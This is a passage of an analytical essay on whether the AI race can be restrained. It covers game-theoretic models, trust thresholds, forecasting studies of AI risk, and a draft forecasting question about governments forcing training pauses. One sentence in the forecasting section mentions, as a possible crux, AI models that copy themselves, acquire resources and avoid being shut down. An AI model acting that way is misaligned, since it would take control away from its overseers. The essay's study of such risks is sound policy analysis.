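If competition law allowed it, rival companies could arrange a matched delay without waiting for the US or Chinese government to act. One company would announce that it would hold back a finished model for three months, and for three more if a named competitor also held back a finished model for three months. Outside evaluators would first confirm that the model was ready to sell. If the competitor refused, the first company would have lost three months. Irving's unilateral pause would test much the same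 thing, but naming the competitor and the deadline would make a refusal easier to interpret.

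## How expectations change the outcome, and what changes expectations

A company that offered to delay a model if a named rival did the same would have to guess how the rival would respond, and the rival would have to guess whether the company meant it. Their guesses would partly decide whether the delay happened. Expectations about restraint can therefore be self-fulfilling. If every company and government thinks restraint is hopeless, none of them has much reason to try it, but it may hold if they all expect it to. How far this applies to AI depends on what a developer would gain by racing while the others held back.

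### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who say that nobody can leave the race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which two players each choose whether to race or hold back. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that both hold back. Trust makes no difference, because even a player who is certain that the other will hold back does better by racing.

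In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If AI development has this structure, each player does best by restraining if the other restrains and by racing if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the players' expectations of each other decide which one they reach.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a stag hunt for anyone who takes the danger seriously enough. The essay responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control deal on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other might. Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no precedent. A country can build nuclear weapons without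 using them, but in Ash's view building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. Ash thought the chance of catastrophe would have to be well above 50 percent to outweigh the disadvantage of holding back.

The essay's model is simple. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that the winner controls, and let losing to such an AI cost the same amount. Let D be the cost of a catastrophe in which the winner loses control, and q the chance of that happening. If nobody builds superintelligence, both players get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The average payoffs are then:

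- both restrain: 0
- race while the other restrains: (1 − q)W − qD
- restrain while the other races: −(1 − q)W − qD
- both race: −qD

Racing against a player who restrains is worse than joint restraint when

q > W / (W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, this crossover lies at 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the crossover falls to 10 percent. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, so the author concludes that an agreement is feasible by the two men's own estimates, at least in game-theoretic terms. Each side would need assurance that the other was complying more than it would need enforcement, since neither would want to break the agreement while the other kept it.

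The author does not work out how much assurance the players would need, but the payoffs imply an answer. A player should restrain only if the chance c that the other will restrain satisfies

c > (1 − q)W / (qD).

Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. A leader who puts q at 20 percent should restrain if the rival is at least 44 percent likely to restrain too. At 12 percent, the leader needs to be at least 81 percent confident that the rival will restrain, and at exactly 10 percent, the leader needs to be certain. A leader whose q is just above the 10 percent crossover is therefore in a stag hunt, but will still race unless almost sure that the rival will restrain.

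Ash's fear of losing also matters, because how bad losing would be affects the trust required, though not the crossover. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the leader who puts q at 20 percent needs 62 percent confidence in the rival instead of 44 percent.

One reader of the essay objected that victory might be as good as a catastrophe is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the whole universe for whatever they value. The reader added that a leader might also see superintelligence as their only chance to avoid dying of old age. The author replied that most government leaders don't take life extension into account, though heads of AI companies might. Either consideration would raise W and move the crossover up.

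The two players may also disagree about q. If American leaders put it at 20 percent and Chinese leaders at 5 percent, and both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, China is better off racing whatever the United States does. Trust alone would not change that unless China's leaders also became more worried.

Other assumptions produce two further games.

| Game | When the race would fit it | Best choice |
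|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Catastrophe is very unlikely, and winning is worth more than losing costs | Race, and both players prefer it that way |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The chance of catastrophe is below the crossover | Race, though both would prefer joint restraint |
| Stag hunt | The chance of catastrophe is above the crossover | Do what the other player does |
| Harmony | Catastrophe is certain if anyone builds, or is likely enough and even the loser's AI could cause it | Restrain, even alone |

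Barnett's objection to a long ban describes a deadlock, while Tegmark's claim that each government would forbid AGI out of self-interest describes harmony. Beliefs about what rivals will do can decide the outcome only in the stag hunt. All four games model the race as a single decision. But companies that choose again every month can respond to cheating by resuming work, which sometimes sustains cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma.

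### How much trust restraint needs

Each AI company has several rivals, which makes trust harder. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to a company, restraining while anyone else races is worth 0, and racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. If the company thinks the chance that all the others will restrain is c, restraint is worth 4c to it on average, so it should restrain only if c is above 0.75.

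Now suppose the company has four rivals and gives each an independent 0.9 chance of restraining. The chance that all four restrain is 0.9^4, or 0.66, so it races. If it gives each a 0.95 chance, the joint chance is 0.81 and it restrains. If all five companies reason this way, a difference of five percentage points in how much they trust each rival determines whether they all race or all restrain. In both cases the companies will think that events have confirmed their judgement, because each will see that the others made the same choice.

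The number of rivals matters as much as their reliability. If a company thinks each rival has a 0.9 chance of showing restraint, it should restrain itself if it has two rivals but not if it has three. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46 percent thought only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI, while 54 percent thought dozens of states and other groups would. With thirty rivals, even a 0.99 chance for each gives only a 0.74 chance that all of them will show restraint. If the majority is right, an agreement will be much harder to sustain in 2035 than it is now.

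However, it is pessimistic to assume that the four rivals decide independently. A law that binds all of them makes their choices correlated, and if they would either all obey it or all ignore it, the chance that all four comply is 0.9 rather than 0.66. Legislation therefore has an advantage over separate promises, even when no single company is more likely to obey the law than to keep its promise.

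Only 5 percent of the same experts thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and more than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. They may be right, but officials who read the survey as a prediction of what other governments will do have one more reason to wait for an accident before acting.

### When trust is misplaced

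A company can also do worse by being too hopeful. If the company in the example believes the joint chance is 0.81 when it is really 0.6, it will choose restraint and earn 2.4 on average, when racing would have earned it 3. A rival that sees little danger would gain by encouraging this mistake, talking about restraint in public while building in secret. Aschenbrenner and Ash fear this kind of breakout, and the Soviet Union did something similar with biological weapons.

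Inspection gives companies a reason to trust each other. Reducing the harm a company suffers when a rival cheats also helps. Suppose the company could discover the cheating within weeks and restart its own training quickly, so that restraining alone was worth 2 instead of 0. Restraint would then be worth 4c + 2(1 − c), which exceeds 3 when c is above 0.5. Four rivals, each with a 0.9 chance of restraining, would be enough. This favours short commitments that companies renew as long as the others comply. It works only if the others would notice a cheat before it could win outright, and Ash would dispute that they would.

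Too little trust also does harm. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts how, in August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had mainly written. It warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, and Einstein came to regret signing.

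Szilard's fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But what happened later suggests that better information may not end a race. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the American bomb project continued. By then it had money and staff, and the weapon had other uses.

### Convenient beliefs

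Someone who builds frontier AI while fearing it has a reason to believe that others would build it anyway, because this makes their own contribution to the danger look small. Similarly, someone who campaigns for a pause has a reason to believe that governments can stop AI, since few people will give years to a hopeless cause. These motives suggest that each person may have examined the convenient belief less carefully than the inconvenient one, but they don't show that either belief is false.

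Psychologists have found that people tend to like an outcome more when they expect it to happen. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different predictions about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. People rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they thought it more likely, even if they supported his opponent. Kristin Laurin later found that San Franciscans liked a ban on plastic water bottles more just after it took effect than just before.

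If AI works the same way, people who hear that it is inevitable may come to like it more and resist it less, and people who think strict regulation is inevitable may come to like that more too. Nobody seems to have tested either effect with AI. In the closest experiment, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a representative sample of 2,142 Americans saw messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption. This shows that a short message can change what people want from government, but the experiment did not test messages about whether AI can be stopped.

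The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could tell one random group that AI will advance whatever governments do, tell another that governments have slowed technologies before, and tell a third nothing. They would then ask everyone whether they support regulation and, separately, how good they expect AI to be. If the first group supported regulation less than the others but had the same opinion of AI, people would be declining to back a policy they thought useless. If the first group also thought better of AI, they would be rationalising what they saw as inevitable.

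### Eight weeks of argument

Even people without an obvious stake in the answer may not change their minds when they hear the other side. The best test of this so far was about how dangerous AI is rather than whether anyone can govern it, though the two questions turned out to be connected. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

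Eleven participants were sceptics about the danger. Nine of these were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Both sides read and wrote arguments on a shared forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

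The sceptics and the worried participants began by estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a practically permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median estimate was 0.10 percent among sceptics and 25 percent among worried participants. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, because each side described the other's best arguments well in a survey at the end.

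Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how dangerous AI would look if it happened. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

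For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would take it seriously if superforecasters became more worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all if leading alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence rather than conforming, though they also mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason the two sides converged so little.

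### What the forecasters thought about policy

Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates of the danger during the project, and three of the six said this was because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI. One participant went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because coordination and a slowdown had begun to look more likely. Events outside the study had changed these participants' beliefs about whether AI development can be governed, which in turn changed their estimates.

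Yet when asked about particular policies, the worried participants had often expected them to make little difference. People apparently aren't very good at predicting what will change their minds, which is a problem for any method that relies on asking them. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. One question asked about two incidents, the second worse than the first, in which AI killed large numbers of people by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said such incidents would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 percent. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17 percent, lower than where they had started.

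In the study, the median worried participant gave a 5 percent chance that an enforced international agreement would stop or pause AI capabilities research for at least six months by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 3 percent. If that happened, the worried participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 9 percent, compared with about 22 percent if it didn't. The sceptic's estimate would barely change. A world that managed to agree on a pause would probably handle AI better in other ways too, so the difference between 9 and 22 percent doesn't measure how much safety the pause itself would bring.

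The two sides disagreed far more about domestic rules. The median worried participant thought it 80 percent likely that by 2030 the American government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and the median sceptic thought it 10 percent likely. But neither would have changed their estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe if the government introduced this requirement, so their disagreement about governability was not a crux for either of them.

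The institute now runs a much larger panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It began with 339 experts, who make forecasts every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers, nine months apart, about how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups about halved, although about three quarters of participants moved by no more than one point. Nine months of news seem to have narrowed the gap between these groups more than eight weeks of argument narrowed the gap between the opponents of 2023. However,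 the panel's members were not chosen because they disagreed, and it is easier to agree on how important AI will be than on how dangerous it is.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected a restriction to come late argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

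Two days after the survey closed in June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the order, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Because the models were already out, the order did not count as restricting a first release. The government has since lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, according to the headline of Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

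The panel's forecasts of catastrophe assume different speeds of AI progress, not different government policies. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 10 percent chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and if it is slow, 2 percent. The gap doesn't measure the benefit of a deliberate slowdown, because progress might be slow because the technology is hard. A world in which governments hold AI back against strong commercial pressure could be safer or more dangerous than one in which technical difficulty slows it.

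### Writing a question that both sides accept

Two opponents who want to test their beliefs about governability should first identify which part of it they disagree about. For example, the June order was evidence that a government can restrict access to a model within days, but it provided very little evidence about whether a government can stop a company from training one. They also need a question about an event that could plausibly go either way within a few years.

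The wording must then settle borderline cases in advance. For example, a Mantic question about government restrictions on AI models counts legal requirements but not recommendations that a company chose to follow. Short questions are less likely to be misread. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that respondents probably misread one of the panel's questions because it was long and complicated, and suggests asking directly for the probability of each outcome.

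Here is a question about whether governments can control the pace of AI:

*Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028, will a national government or the European Union legally force a leading AI company to stop or postpone a training run for at least 90 days?*

- A leading company is one of the five with the best public models on Epoch AI's capabilities index on the day of the order.
- The government must give safety or security as its reason, and the order must restrict training. Limits on selling or exporting a finished model don't count.
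- Voluntary pauses don't count, and neither do requests that the company could lawfully refuse.
- All 90 days must fall within the period, and the government, a court or an outside evaluator with access to the company's records must confirm that the company complied.
- Each opponent chooses one judge, those two choose a third, and a majority settles any dispute.

The opponents should test the wording on past events before they use it. The June order would not count because it restricted access, and OpenAI's training halt after the Hugging Face attack would not count because it was voluntary. If one of them thinks either event should have counted, they disagree about the question itself and can reword it.

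The opponents then write down their forecasts separately before discussing them. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a workshop that used a similar procedure, in which participants investigate, discuss, estimate and finally combine their answers. The organisers also gave participants data on how governments had treated comparable innovations. Such data would give the opponents a common starting point.

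The sceptic gives a pause a 0.24 chance of working, and the optimist gives it 0.52. Suppose they agree that such an order has a 0.5 chance of happening if a pause would work and a 0.2 chance if it would fail. All of these numbers are invented. The sceptic should then give an order a 0.27 chance of happening, and the optimist should give it 0.36. The table shows what each should believe afterwards.

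| | Now | If there is an order | If there is no order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Optimist | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

On average, the gap between them would shrink by only 8 to 10 percent, not much more than the reduction expected from the best question in the 2023 study. But their threshold for attempting a pause was 0.4. An order would move the sceptic past that threshold, so both would recommend the same policy. Without an order, the optimist would be almost exactly at the threshold and would have good reason to look for more evidence.

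The sceptic might object that giving a single number would obscure how little she knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates the problem with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between one in six and four in six. She could likewise give a range, such as 0.1 to 0.5, and record how an order would change each end.

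She might also reject the 50 and 20 percent because an order in one country is no evidence about China. The two would then need a second question: if the American government issues such an order, will China's government announce a comparable limit on one of its own companies within six months? The answer would bear directly on the trust that a stag hunt requires. They would learn it only after an American order, so they should write both questions now.
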